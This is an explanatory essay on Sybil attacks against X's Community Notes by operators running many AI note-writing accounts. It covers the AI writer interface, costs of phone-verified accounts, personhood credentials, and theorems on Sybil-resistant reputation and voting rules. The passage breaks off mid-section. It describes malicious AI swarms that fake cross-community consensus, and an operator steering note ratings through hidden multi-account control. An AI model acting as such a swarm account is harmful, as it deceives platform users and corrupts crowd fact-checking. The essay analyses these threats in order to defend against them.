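# Sybil attacks on crowd fact-checking by operators of many AI note writers, and how far bridging resists them

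## How Community Notes works and what an AI writer may do

Community Notes is the crowd fact-checking system of X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short corrections, called notes, to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under the post only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. This scoring method, called bridging, rewards support from people who usually disagree rather than the number of supporters.

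Since September 2025, software has also been able to write notes. An AI writer is an account that automatically finds posts, researches them with a language model and proposes notes. One person or organisation, the operator, can run several AI writers. This exposes Community Notes to a Sybil attack, in which one party acts through many accounts that the system counts as separate participants. X gives different kinds of account different powers, and these determine how much such an operator could do.

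### The life of a note

When somebody doubts a post, any contributor (an enrolled volunteer) who has earned the right to write notes may propose one on it. Other users can press a button to request a note, and X alerts the contributors with the best writing records once a post has enough requests, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, a review of the programme's first four years by Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025).

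X's developer guide limits an AI writer's note to 280 characters, which must include a link to a source. In *World's First AI Community Note*, the developer nathanpmyoung offers a model note for answering rumours of Donald Trump's death: "Trump was seen golfing on August 29, 2025, according to Reuters," followed by the link. The note does not call the post false or summarise it.

At first only contributors see the proposed note, and they can rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X codes these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and Li and Bakker (2026) do the same in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, a three-month field trial of their own AI writer. Raters can also tick reasons, for instance that the note cites good sources or that the post didn't need a note.

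An algorithm, whose code and data X publishes, uses the ratings to assign each note one of three statuses. Every note starts as Needs More Ratings and stays there unless the algorithm marks it Helpful, which makes it visible to all users, or Not Helpful. In practice, a note generally needs at least ten ratings to become Helpful and at least five to become Not Helpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme at X.

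Most notes never reach Helpful status. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of public data for the R Street Institute, Purnell (2026) counted 392,451 notes by human writers between September 2025 and March 2026, of which 8.9 percent reached that status. Purnell also points out that Needs More Ratings holds two groups of notes. Some have drawn too few raters. Others have dozens of ratings, perhaps mostly favourable, but the support comes from one political side, so the algorithm holds them back. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, 54 percent of the notes in this status had fewer than ten ratings, so lack of attention alone was enough to keep about half of them off the site.

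A note's status can also change. The Columbia Journalism Review followed a note on a post claiming, without credible evidence, that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. A contributor proposed the note on the day of the post, and it became Helpful about three hours later. Then an account named Shadow of Ezra asked its Telegram channel's subscribers, about 160,000 people, to rate the note down, and after roughly a day the note was back at Needs More Ratings. The subscribers may have brought the note down, though ordinary late ratings can have the same effect. The case shows that anyone who can summon ratings has a kind of influence that they could not get by writing notes, however many they wrote.

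### From Birdwatch to AI writers

The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot for a small group of users in the United States, with the notes on a separate site. The pilot selected the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, regardless of who gave them. Mohammadi and colleagues report that contributors favoured notes by people of their own party. The company then replaced the count with bridging. In late 2022 it renamed the programme Community Notes and began to show successful notes directly under posts. It admitted contributors country by country over the next two years, and Gadgets To Use (2024) put the total at 69 countries when India joined in April 2024. The public data that Purnell downloaded in March 2026 list 1,407,713 participants.

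Other platforms copied the design. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports that Meta ended its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduced community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and that TikTok launched a version named Footnotes. YouTube has tested notes on videos. Entry conditions differ slightly between platforms. Meta, for example, accepts two-factor authentication in place of a verified phone number.

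X announced its programme for AI writers in July 2025. Developers could at first only practise in a test mode, and BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* quotes the company's promise that the bots "must earn the ability to write notes". The first AI writer entered on 2 September 2025. Purnell counts 93 AI-written notes in that month and 8,109 in February 2026. By June an AI writer that X itself runs was producing 52 percent of all notes with Helpful status. (X opened a second route in February 2026, Collaborative Notes, in which its chatbot Grok drafts a note on request and contributors then improve it. That route lies outside the interface for developers.)

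### Who may rate and who may write

A human contributor needs an X account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules. The phone number must not belong to another contributor account, a condition that Gadgets To Use still listed in 2024. Twitter's *Signing up*, a guide from the Birdwatch period, explained that such conditions make contributors more likely to be "real people instead of bots or adversary actors".

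A newly admitted human contributor can rate notes straight away but must earn the right to write them. Twitter explained in 2022 that newcomers start with a rating score of zero and may write once they reach five. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it does not. Writers who repeatedly produce Not Helpful notes can temporarily lose the right to write.

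X reversed this for AI writers. The operator signs up for X's developer programme and names an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and is not already a Community Notes contributor. Once the account's drafts pass automatic tests, X lets it publish notes up to a daily quota that depends on how its earlier notes fared. The account cannot earn the right to rate notes, even by writing good ones.

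AI may write Community Notes but not rate them. Keith Coleman, the X vice-president in charge of the programme, stated this rule when the company announced AI writers, and TheWrap repeated it in its headline, *X Says AI Will Create, But Never Rate, Community Notes*. Language models, Coleman said, "make mistakes, they hallucinate things, they can be biased". Li, De and colleagues (2025), who include Coleman and other members of X's team, give a more principled defence in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They argue that people's trust in a note depends much more on who evaluated it than on who drafted it, so machines can safely add proposals as long as a varied group of humans decides which ones appear. Purnell proposes relaxing the rule so that AI raters can help with the backlog, with less weight than humans and a clear label.

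X bars AI from rating notes and will not enrol an existing contributor's account as an AI writer, so an AI writer's account starts with no power to rate, by program or by hand. But both rules apply only to that account, and neither stops the person behind it from rating notes with a separate contributor account that has its own phone number.

### The five functions of the AI interface

An AI writer interacts with Community Notes through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that one program can send to another. Miller and colleagues list five functions.

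- **Fetch posts.** The writer receives a feed of candidate posts. X compiles the feeds from note requests and from other signs of doubt, such as users asking Grok whether a post is true. In June 2026 the smallest feed carried about 428 posts a day and the largest about 24,400.
- **Evaluate a draft.** A model scores the draft on whether it addresses the claims in the post without adding opinion, and so on whether raters are likely to find it helpful.
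- **Submit a note.** The note enters the same pool as human notes, with a label that marks it as AI-generated.
- **Delete a note.** The writer can withdraw its own note, though the note still counts in the record that determines its quota.
- **Read status and ratings.** The writer learns how its own notes are doing. One with a strong record also gets running totals of the ratings, grouped by the raters' inferred viewpoint.

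None of the five casts a rating. X's reference page for developers has no command for it either.

The operator decides what happens between fetching a post and submitting a note. In the program that nathanpmyoung built, which wrote the first AI note to win Helpful status, one language model searched the web and another drafted the note. The program then checked whether the linked page supported the text and whether the original post was sarcastic before submitting the note to X, where, nathanpmyoung stresses, only humans voted on it. Li and Bakker's program also decided whether to write a note at all. It skipped 29 percent of the posts it fetched because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9 percent for lack of evidence.

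An AI writer can submit only one note per post, but this limit, too, applies to each account. Li and Bakker ran several accounts, and a small bug once let different accounts write on the same post. As a result, 17 of their 1,597 posts received more than one note from the team. The number is trivial and nothing suggests bad intent, but the case shows that a limit on each account can fail to limit the operator.

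### One operator with twenty AI writers

Suppose one operator runs twenty AI writers. Each has its own X account and daily quota, and X counts them as twenty participants even though the same software may run them all. They are Sybil accounts in the technical sense, whatever the operator intends. Running several accounts is ordinary practice. X's own AI writer uses more than one to test new features without disturbing the working version. Miller and colleagues count 65 accounts that ever began the admission process, 32 that went on to publish a note for rating, and 19 that were still active in June 2026, so twenty more would roughly double the active population.

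In the first version of the case, the operator has no rater accounts (contributor accounts that can rate notes). The twenty writers can produce many notes, including several on one post, but raters the operator doesn't control decide each note's status.

The operator still has some control over which posts get a note. X's users shape the feeds with their requests, and human writers can write notes on any post they like, but an AI writer chooses which posts in the feeds to write about. This choice may matter a good deal, because 42 percent of posts with a Helpful note in June 2026 had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues read this as a sign that people saw the AI note and were content with it, which is plausible for many of the posts. But the figure doesn't show how often a human would have written a note if the AI writers hadn't.

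In the second version, the operator also controls rater accounts, each admitted as if it belonged to a separate human volunteer, and can use them to rate its own notes up and other people's notes down. A defence against one of these powers may do nothing about another. For example, a quota limits the number of notes but not the votes, and even a good scoring rule applies only to notes that somebody has chosen to write.

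Bridging might help because accounts that always vote alike add support from only one side, however many there are. To raise a note's score by votes alone, the operator would need rater accounts whose past ratings place them on opposing sides, and those are harder to get than twenty accounts that all vote the same way.

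## What a Sybil attack is and what an extra identity costs

Community Notes counts accounts because X has no direct way to count people. Peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or run calculations for one another, have the same problem. They guard against a dishonest computer by giving the same job to several computers, but this fails if one party controls them all. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 Microsoft Research paper by Douceur, defines such an attack as "the forging of multiple identities". His colleague Brian Zill suggested the name, which comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

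Douceur distinguishes an entity, the party that acts, from an identity, the lasting name that others use to deal with it. In Community Notes, the operator is the entity and each account is an identity.

### Douceur's argument

Suppose a participant in a network must decide, using only the messages it receives, which identities belong to different parties. It could rely on a trusted agency, test the identities itself, or accept those vouched for by identities it has already accepted. Douceur examines how well testing and vouching can distinguish parties without a trusted agency.

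Two parties can prove they are separate only by doing something that one could not do alone, so a test has to use up some resource. The tester might set each identity a timed puzzle that a computer can solve only by trying hundreds of thousands of numbers, though anyone can check the answer in one step. Twenty correct answers within the time limit would show that there were twenty computers only if all participants had equal computers. In practice computers differ, and the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so a party with twenty times that participant's computing power can pass as twenty.

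The tester must also test everyone at once. Otherwise a single computer can solve the puzzle for any number of identities, one after another. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can ask each identity to keep a large file and demand new excerpts from it at any time. But honest participants would then have to give up most of their disk space to the test.

Vouching has the same weakness. If the network accepts any newcomer that three accepted identities vouch for, an attacker that gets three identities past the test can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain extra identities if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 100 honest participants, it can pass the tests of each group of three under a different name and end up with 33 identities.

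Douceur concludes that a network without an authority can keep identities distinct only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone simultaneously, and the number of parties who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number of dishonest parties. He considers these conditions unrealistic in any large system. His proofs assume that every message arrives, so keeping identities distinct is even harder in a real network. The proofs don't show that an attack is cheap, because its cost depends on the resource.

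An authority could in principle solve the problem by giving each party only one identity. But Levine, Shields and Margolin (2006) point out in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this. In practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

The argument applies to X even though it is a central company, because X doesn't know which accounts belong to the same person. For human contributors, it relies largely on phone numbers, which mobile carriers issue. Douceur calls this kind of dependence implicit certification and warns that a change to the outside mechanism, made for unrelated reasons, can remove the protection. His example is a storage system that identified computers by their internet addresses while engineers were proposing a privacy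 feature that would loosen central control of those addresses. A phone number also works as a resource test in Douceur's sense, because whoever can pay for more numbers can present more contributors.

### What counts as a Sybil attack

Collusion looks similar to a Sybil attack from the outside. When Shadow of Ezra asked a Telegram channel's subscribers to rate down the note about Jacqueline Kennedy, those who complied may all have been real people with one account each. If so, a perfect identity check would have admitted them all. Spam differs from a Sybil attack because it needs only volume. One account can send a thousand bad notes, and a quota will stop it, at least until the operator opens more accounts.

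False-name voting is narrower than a Sybil attack because it requires the extra identities to vote. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) mentions the corresponding question in economics of whether an agent gains by taking part under more than one identifier. An operator with twenty AI writers that cannot rate notes is not doing false-name voting, but it may still gain from having twenty writing quotas.

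It helps to try the definition on three owners of AI writers.

- **Twenty secret accounts.** One operator runs them and hides the connection. X gives each account its own quota and has no reason to treat them as one. This is a Sybil attack on any reading.
- **Twenty declared accounts.** The owner tells X about all of them. Nobody has forged anything in the ordinary sense of the word, yet if X still grants twenty quotas, the owner has the same capacity as the secret operator. They remain Sybil accounts because of how X counts them. What the declaration changes is that X can now choose to count them as one, without any detective work (what X does with accounts it knows to be connected is a separate matter).
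- **Twenty hobbyists with one shared model.** Twenty people each run an AI writer on the same language model. There are as many entities as accounts, so there is no Sybil attack. But the notes may share the model's mistakes, and agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty people who looked things up separately. No identity check will detect this.

The hobbyists are harder to classify if they all install the same packaged program and never change it. Whoever maintains the program then decides which posts get notes and what the notes say, so the accounts have twenty owners but, in practice, one operator. The definition depends on control, which is harder to establish than ownership.

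### Cheap pseudonyms

Douceur worried about one party holding many identities at once. An operator can also use them one after another, dropping an account with a bad record and opening a new one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed how this affects a community that depends on reputation.

In each round of their model, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2, while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up a pseudonym's history, but nobody knows who is behind it. Cooperation is stable when names are permanent, because anyone who defects can expect punishment in the next round. But if names are replaceable, a player can defect, discard the name and return as a newcomer with no history.

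In theory, the players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single defection, but one malicious player or one honest mistake would then end cooperation for everyone. In the arrangement that survives both, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes defect against them. This gives players a reason to keep a good name, because anyone who abandons it has to start again as a newcomer.

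The dues lower the average payoff per round. If a fraction α of the players leaves and is replaced in each round, it falls from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α), which is about 0.95 when a tenth are replaced. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does appreciably better. Treating newcomers more kindly would not avoid the loss, because players could then gain by misbehaving and coming back under a new name.

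Community Notes imposes dues of this kind through its entry conditions for human contributors and its record-based quotas for AI writers. These rules discourage operators from abandoning an account, but they do less against an operator who prepares accounts in advance. In the model each player has one name at a time, whereas an operator can let twenty accounts reach the six-month minimum age at the same time. Only the work each account must do separately, such as rating notes accurately, grows with the number of accounts.

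An alternative is to charge an entry fee, so that newcomers who pay can be trusted immediately. But the same sum matters more to some people than to others. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. A fee high enough to deter wealthy players from buying new identities keeps poor players out.

### The market price of an account

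Most platforms ask a new user for a phone number and send it a code by text message. A grey market sells these verifications in bulk, using large banks of SIM cards and virtual numbers. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks this market for more than 500 platforms. According to its *Methodology*, a script collects each vendor's price and stock, and the index averages the prices, giving more weight to vendors with more stock.

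Verifying an X account costs about $0.10 on average worldwide, the same as for Instagram, compared with $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). Prices vary even more by country. In the year to July 2025, the average verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia.

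High prices in Japan protect a platform only if an account's country of registration matters. It does on Telegram and WhatsApp, where other users can see the phone number. The researchers found that prices rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp before 61 national elections, which suggests that operators were buying local numbers. They found no such link on platforms like Facebook and Instagram, where most readers won't notice that an account posting about one country's election was registered in another, so an operator can buy numbers wherever they are cheapest.

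At ten cents each, twenty verifications for X cost two dollars. The actual cost would be somewhat higher because some purchases fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. Much of the difference came from the use of virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise, instead of physical SIM cards. If only 21 percent worked on X and the buyer paid for every attempt, twenty successful verifications would still cost less than ten dollars.

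The index covers only the price of the text message, though, and a rater account must also meet the programme's other entry conditions, so two dollars isn't enough to get twenty accounts. The cost of changing a note's status also depends on how the algorithm combines the ratings.

Governments can push the price up. In April 2025 Britain became the first country in Europe to outlaw SIM farms. Russia banned third-party registration, and vendors suspended sales of Russian verifications that September. They kept selling numbers from other countries, so a ban in one country may mostly move the trade to another.

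### When several accounts share one resource

One phone number can often verify several accounts, so an operator can spread its price across them. Maleki and colleagues call the resulting saving identity amortisation. In the simplest version of their model, a resource such as a SIM card costs K and supports up to m accounts, and each account costs a further c. With a separate resource for each account, g accounts cost g(K + c). With shared resources, they cost K⌈g/m⌉ + gc, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Sharing reduces the total cost by a factor of at most m.

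Maleki and colleagues estimated costs using prices that Thomas and colleagues had gathered in 2013 and 2014 for phone-verified Google accounts. A verification code for one account cost 14 cents, a SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents, and the other steps cost about half a cent per account. Five accounts per SIM card is a cautious guess based on the observed reuse. At these prices, twenty accounts with separate codes cost $2.91. With four shared SIM cards, they cost $1.79 at 42 cents per card and $0.67 at 14 cents per card. A platform that assumes each account has its own phone number therefore overestimates the operator's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

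The prices are old. Maleki and colleagues recalculated the factor using the Cambridge index's recent code prices for the United States and Britain and got a range of 1.2 to 4.3, but the other inputs still dated from the earlier study. The cheapest verified Google accounts then sold for 8.5 cents, less than it cost to verify an account with its own number. This could be further evidence that accounts shared numbers, but a cheaper source of numbers would also explain it.

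The model is most useful for comparing defences. The table shows how several changes would affect an operator with sixty accounts, assuming that SIM cards cost 42 cents and the operator always picks the cheapest combination. The honest user needs one account and buys a single code.

| Change | Added cost for the operator | Added cost for an honest user | Factor by which the platform overestimates the operator's cost |
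|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | – | 1.62 |
| One cent more in separate costs per account | $0.60 | $0.01 | 1.56 |
| Codes cost one cent more | $0 | $0.01 | 1.74 |
| SIM cards cost one cent more | $0.12 | $0 | 1.59 |
| At most four accounts per number | $1.26 | $0 | 1.32 |
| At most three accounts per number | $3.36 | $0 | 1.00 |

More expensive codes hurt only honest users, because the operator doesn't buy any. A limit on accounts per number works much better, but it inconveniences people who have a legitimate reason to keep several accounts. The platform must also be able to tell which accounts share a number.

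Maleki and colleagues also studied a real change to such a limit. In 2023, Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing traffic through volunteers' servers, raised its limit from two servers per internet address to eight. An attacker would have needed 938 servers to control a quarter of those that act as directories for hidden websites, and the change reduced the number of addresses required for them from 469 to 118. The modelled price of the attack fell by 8 to 72 percent, depending on how much an address costs relative to a server.

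Community Notes allows only one rater account per phone number, which is the strictest possible limit. But a vendor can still spread the price of a SIM card over other services, since one card can serve hundreds of platforms. AI writers share the program that runs them, which is more valuable than a shared phone number. Once an operator has built it, each extra writer adds little expense beyond an account and the language model's running costs.

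Cheaper accounts give an operator proportionally more influence only if each account adds the same amount. This is nearly the case for writing notes when each account has its own quota. Bridging is designed to stop influence over a note from rising in proportion to the number of raters, so cheaper rater accounts do not necessarily bring an equal gain in influence.

### A bot farm of 200,000 accounts

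X gave an idea of the scale in August 2026, when it announced that it had found "a bot farm of approximately 200,000 accounts", which it suspected was Chinese. About 200 of the accounts had posted about American AI and energy policy, claiming for instance that data centres drive up household electricity bills. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) noted that X gave no details about who ran the accounts, how many people they reached or what the rest were doing.

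At the index's average price, phone verification for 200,000 accounts would cost about $20,000. If all of them had joined the 1.4 million Community Notes participants in the public data of March 2026, they would have made up about one in eight of the total. Nothing in X's announcement suggests that they rated notes, and many might have failed the entry conditions.

Many accounts can also achieve very little. DiResta (2026), who spent years analysing such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, warns in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* against mistaking evidence of effort for evidence of impact. Her example is six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 American midterm elections. They had produced 705,864 tweets, 84 percent of which received no likes. The warning applies less well to rating, because a rating, unlike a tweet, goes straight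 to the algorithm and needs no audience to have an effect.

DiResta adds that platforms can see internet addresses, login patterns and devices, which may reveal where a network operates but not always who directs it. An operator who shares addresses and devices across accounts spends less on each account but leaves more of these traces, which raises the risk of losing all the accounts at once.

### What language models change

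Until recently, a convincing fake account needed a person to run it, which made it expensive. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) that language models remove this limit. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards a common goal while varying their tone and content. By their definition, the agents also adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

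Detectors usually look for accounts that behave too much alike, as older botnets did when they posted the same text at the same times. A swarm can be harder to detect because it can give each account its own slang, habits and schedule for months. Schroeder and colleagues contrast such swarms with Russia's human-run operation on Twitter in 2016, when one percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

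Of the dangers Schroeder and colleagues describe, synthetic consensus bears most directly on Community Notes. A swarm could plant the same claim in communities that normally disagree, so that it seems to have support on all sides. Crowds judge well only when their members judge independently, and here a single operator would supply many of the judgements. But Schroeder and colleagues are writing about posts and likes, present the harms as conditional, and don't test whether a swarm could deceive a bridging algorithm.

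There is still little evidence of such swarms in use. Researchers have found a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. But in October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder and Badji, 2026) reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale.

A language model makes a fake account more believable, but each account still needs a phone number and the hardware behind it, which is why the Cambridge team regards numbers as a choke point. Human labour was a separate cost for every account. Maleki and colleagues' formula suggests that as this cost falls, the resources that accounts can share make up more of the total, and the error in assuming separate resources grows.

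In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Schroeder, Marcus and Kunst want to change the economics of faking a consensus so that it "costs the attacker a fortune". Phone verification, at ten cents an account, is far too cheap to achieve this.

### Personhood credentials

One proposal would make identities scarce by tying them to human beings. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that proves its holder is a person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, which could be a government, gives each eligible person at most one, after a check with an offline part, such as an in-person visit or a physical document. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The website knows them by a pseudonym that works only there. The same credential cannot open a second account on that site,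 and neither the issuer nor other websites can trace what the holder does there.

In 2001, Friedman and Resnick proposed "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers", which limit each person to one certified pseudonym. They explained the cryptography with an envelope. A player puts a letter with a new pseudonym into an envelope, together with carbon paper, and signs the outside. An intermediary checks that this person has not asked before and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which certifies the pseudonym without the intermediary seeing it. Ford and Strauss proposed a low-tech version called pseudonym parties, where people turn up in person and each receives one online persona. They attribute abuse to disposable identities rather than to anonymity itself. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reported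 that World, a company that verifies people by their biometrics, had begun to offer its tools to banks alongside checks on AI agents.

Credentials exclude some people. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of internet users have no identity documents, that biometrics put privacy at risk, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may depend on anonymity, which real-name rules would take away. Adler and colleagues designed their credential to protect anonymity, but it still requires an issuer that people can reach and trust. *Clear Human Web* (2026) describes a system built on state-issued digital identities and acknowledges that the system leaves out residents of other countries and anyone without a suitable personal device. Such a system would also let a government eventually cut off someone's access to websites by revoking their digital identity. Allowing several issuers gives people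 more choice, but a website that accepted them all would have to allow for the fact that one person could hold a credential from each.

Even a perfect credential wouldn't keep bots out, because it proves only that a person obtained the account. That person can then hand the account to an AI agent, a limit that Adler and colleagues acknowledge. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more broadly that such checks restrict who gets in but not how influence accumulates later. The effect on an operator with twenty AI writers would depend on how many accounts X allowed per person. If X allowed one, the operator would need nineteen other people to lend their credentials.

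Such people may not be hard to find. Idena, an online network that verified humans by having them all take a test at the same time, met Douceur's demand for simultaneous checks. *Clear Human Web*, citing research by Ohlhaver and colleagues, reports that many Idena accounts still ended up in hidden pools, whose organisers at best paid participants for access to their keys, and that by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40 percent of all accounts. Under a rule of one account per person, an extra identity costs whatever a verified person will accept for lending theirs.

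## Why rules that treat all accounts alike cannot be Sybil-proof

Suppose a hundred people vote on whether to show a note under a post, and the note wins 55 to 45. An operator who wants to block it adds eleven accounts that vote against it, and the note loses 56 to 55. Twenty accounts would reverse any margin below twenty. Nobody could detect the attack from the totals alone, because 111 real people could have voted the same way.

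Majority voting is a symmetric (or anonymous) rule, meaning that the result would stay the same if accounts swapped names and nothing else changed. A symmetric rule can still give accounts different weights. For example, it could count experienced raters double, as long as accounts with the same experience got the same weight. Most people would call this fair, and it is hard to see how else a platform should treat strangers. But a symmetric rule can be Sybil-proof, meaning that no operator gains by adding accounts, only if it ignores most of the information in the votes or ratings. Researchers have proved versions of this for reputation scores and for voting.

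### Cheng and Friedman's theorem

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied systems in which participants report how much they trust one another. The reports form a graph in which each account is a point, and an arrow from one account to another is labelled with how much the first trusts the second. A reputation function uses this graph to give every account a score. PageRank, which search engines use to rank web pages by the links between them, is a well-known example.

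The operator starts with one account and can replace it with any number of accounts. It can link these to one another however it likes and divide among them the trust the original account received, but it cannot increase the trust that honest accounts give it. Merging all its accounts back into one would restore the original trust graph.

A function is Sybil-proof in value if none of the operator's accounts can end up with a higher score than the original had. It is Sybil-proof in rank if none of them can draw level with or overtake an account that used to rank above the original. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof in rank, except a trivial one that always ranks all accounts equally.

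The proof starts from a graph in which one account, say Anna's, ranks above the operator's. Such a graph exists for any nontrivial function. The operator copies the entire graph using new accounts, including a fake Anna, with the same trust links as the originals. The graph now has two identical halves with no links between them. Swapping the halves changes only the names, so a symmetric function must give both Annas the same score. The operator used to rank below Anna and now owns an account that ranks level with her, although no honest account has ever trusted it.

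The theorem assumes that the function gives each account one public score, the same for every observer, that the honest part of the graph does not change while the operator acts, and that extra accounts are free. It also counts a tie as a success, since the fake Anna never scores higher than the real one. That last assumption is mild if a platform grants powers to everyone above a certain score.

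Copying the whole graph of Community Notes, which has 1.4 million participants, would cost about $140,000 in phone verification alone, at ten cents each. But a stronger version of the theorem says that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof in rank even if the operator may add only one account. Loiseau (2016) presents this version in *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides, from a textbook chapter by Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011), *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*. Every symmetric function therefore has some graph in which a single extra account improves the operator's rank. The extra account may still be useless in most graphs, including the one a given platform has.

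### What an asymmetric function escapes and what it gives up

The proof fails if the graph contains an account that the operator cannot copy. A platform can choose an honest account as a starting point and score all others by the trust that reaches them from there. Only one half of the graph then contains the starting point, so the two halves are no longer interchangeable. No trust reaches the other half, so the fake Anna scores zero. Cheng and Friedman describe a family of such scoring functions, based on paths and flows, and give conditions under which they are Sybil-proof.

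One of them, max-flow, treats each trust link as a pipe with a limited capacity. An account's score is the largest amount that could flow to it from the starting point. Max-flow is Sybil-proof in value because trust can reach the operator's accounts only through links from honest accounts, so none of the operator's accounts can score higher than the original did.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) describe it as Sybil-proof in both value and rank in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, while Loiseau lists it as Sybil-proof in value only. A small example shows that Loiseau is right under the definition above. Suppose the starting point trusts the operator with 1 unit and Anna with 0.5, and the operator trusts Anna with 1. Anna scores 1.5 and the operator scores 1. The operator then splits into two accounts, one that receives the trust and one that holds the link to Anna.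 No trust flows through that link any more, so Anna drops to 0.5 and the operator's first account, still at 1, ranks above her.

PathRank avoids this by scoring an account only on its best single path from the starting point. If Anna's best path runs through the operator, she already ranks below the operator, so the operator gains no rank by cutting her off. Loiseau lists PathRank as Sybil-proof in both value and rank. But PathRank ignores every other path, so an account with one strong path can outrank an account that fifty people trust through slightly weaker ones.

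Both definitions apply to the operator's accounts one at a time, so they can leave out the main benefit of having many. Under max-flow, an operator whose account scores 1 can pass its full trust to nineteen more accounts. Each of the twenty then scores 1, no higher than the original did, but their scores add up to 20. If a platform grants something to each account with a good score, such as a quota of notes, the operator gets it twenty times. Stannat and colleagues therefore add up the scores of all the operator's accounts and divide the total by the score they would get if merged into one. They call an attack strongly beneficial if this ratio can grow without limit, as it can under max-flow.

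Asymmetric functions also require someone to choose the starting account. In a file-sharing network, each participant can start from their own account and get their own ranking of the others. Community Notes shows everyone the same notes, so X would have to decide whose trust counts. Newcomers whom nobody yet trusts would score zero, as fake accounts would. The system's protection would also depend on how many links honest users give to Sybil accounts.

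### Voting rules that withstand false names

A vote does not include trust links between accounts. A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes under other names. This is far stricter than the usual requirement that voters have no reason to misstate their preferences. Majority voting between two options meets the usual requirement but is not false-name-proof, as the example of the eleven accounts showed.

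*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies exactly which symmetric rules are false-name-proof, neutral (they treat the options alike), and never give a voter a reason to abstain. With two options, the most responsive of these rules chooses an option if every vote supports it and otherwise decides by coin toss. Under that rule, a note with a hundred votes for it and one against would have the same chance of appearing as a note with one vote for and one against.

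A few steps show why. Write P(a, b) for the probability that the note appears when a votes are for it and b against.

1. A supporter who has already voted must not gain from a second vote, so P(2, b) cannot be higher than P(1, b).
2. A second vote might also come from a different supporter, who must not be worse off for voting, so P(2, b) cannot be lower than P(1, b) either. The two are equal.
3. The same reasoning covers the third vote, the fourth and so on, and also the votes against. Every contested vote therefore has the same result as a vote of one to one.
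4. A neutral rule must give both options an equal chance when they have one vote each, so P(1, 1) is one half.

With more options, the rule is less likely to choose even an option that every voter ranks first. In Conitzer's general form, the rule chooses an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise it draws two options at random, picks the one that all voters prefer, and tosses a coin if they disagree. If there are three options and all voters rank the same one first, that option wins at most two times in three, because one of the three possible pairs leaves it out.

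Neutrality is the condition that fits Community Notes least well, since showing a note and leaving a post alone are different kinds of decision. Without it, step 4 no longer applies, and the rule can use any fixed probability in place of the coin. It could, for example, hide every contested note or show them all. Both of these rules are false-name-proof, but only because one account can already do as much as many. Under the first, a single objector can block any note, and under the second, a single supporter can get any note shown.

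### A head start for the status quo

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, get a more useful result by distinguishing between changing the status quo and keeping it. They build on *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), which treats the status quo as a special option in every vote. They also set a weaker goal than making extra accounts worthless. They require safety, meaning that Sybil accounts cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and liveness, meaning that the genuine voters can still change it if enough of them agree.

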